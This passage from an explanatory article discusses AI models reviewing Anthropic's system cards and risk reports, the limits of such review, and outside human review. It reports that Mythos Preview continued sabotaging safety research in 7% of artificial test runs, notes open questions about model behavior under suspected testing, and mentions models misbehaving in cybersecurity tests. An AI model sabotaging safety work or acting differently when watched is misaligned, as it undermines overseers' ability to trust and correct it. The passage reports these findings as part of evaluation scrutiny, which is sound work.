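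Mythos Preview's review also gave the draft an all-clear, calling it broadly accurate and candid and reporting "no false statements and no evidence of bad-faith omission". But Mythos Preview had compared the draft with what Anthropic's staff were saying to one another. If the staff had all overlooked a problem, a draft that omitted it would still have matched their discussions. Even a reliable reviewer could therefore have certified only that the report fairly summarized what the staff believed.

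There were other reasons to treat this review with caution. When the AI Security Institute gave models a fabricated record in which they had already begun to sabotage safety research, Mythos Preview continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 1% for Opus 4.8. The setting was artificial, and nothing suggests that Mythos Preview sabotaged the review. Anthropic also had to tell it to avoid discussion of its earlier reviews, because without that instruction it found its review of the Opus 4.7 card and wrote a very similar one.

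According to All Things How, a technology site, that earlier review noted that Anthropic had assembled the assessment under time pressure, that it was still unclear how the model behaves when it suspects it is being tested, and that there was less evidence from internal use than for some earlier models. Anthropic broadly agreed with the review and released the model.

Mythos Preview doesn't seem to favor work just because another Claude model produced it. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that telling the model a transcript was Claude's raised its rating by less than 0.2 points out of 10. A model without that bias can still miss the same flaws as other models in its family. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card*, an outside critique, objects that most of the AI evaluators used for the card come from one family, so their agreement may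 reflect shared assumptions. One set of tests in the card used judges from three companies.

People can review these reports as well. Anthropic's Stress-Testing Team and METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025). Both could read the passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, and Anthropic revised the report in response to their comments.

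Published verdicts can also change. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported that the company had judged an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, to pose very low alignment risk. In its September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic put the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low rather than very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.
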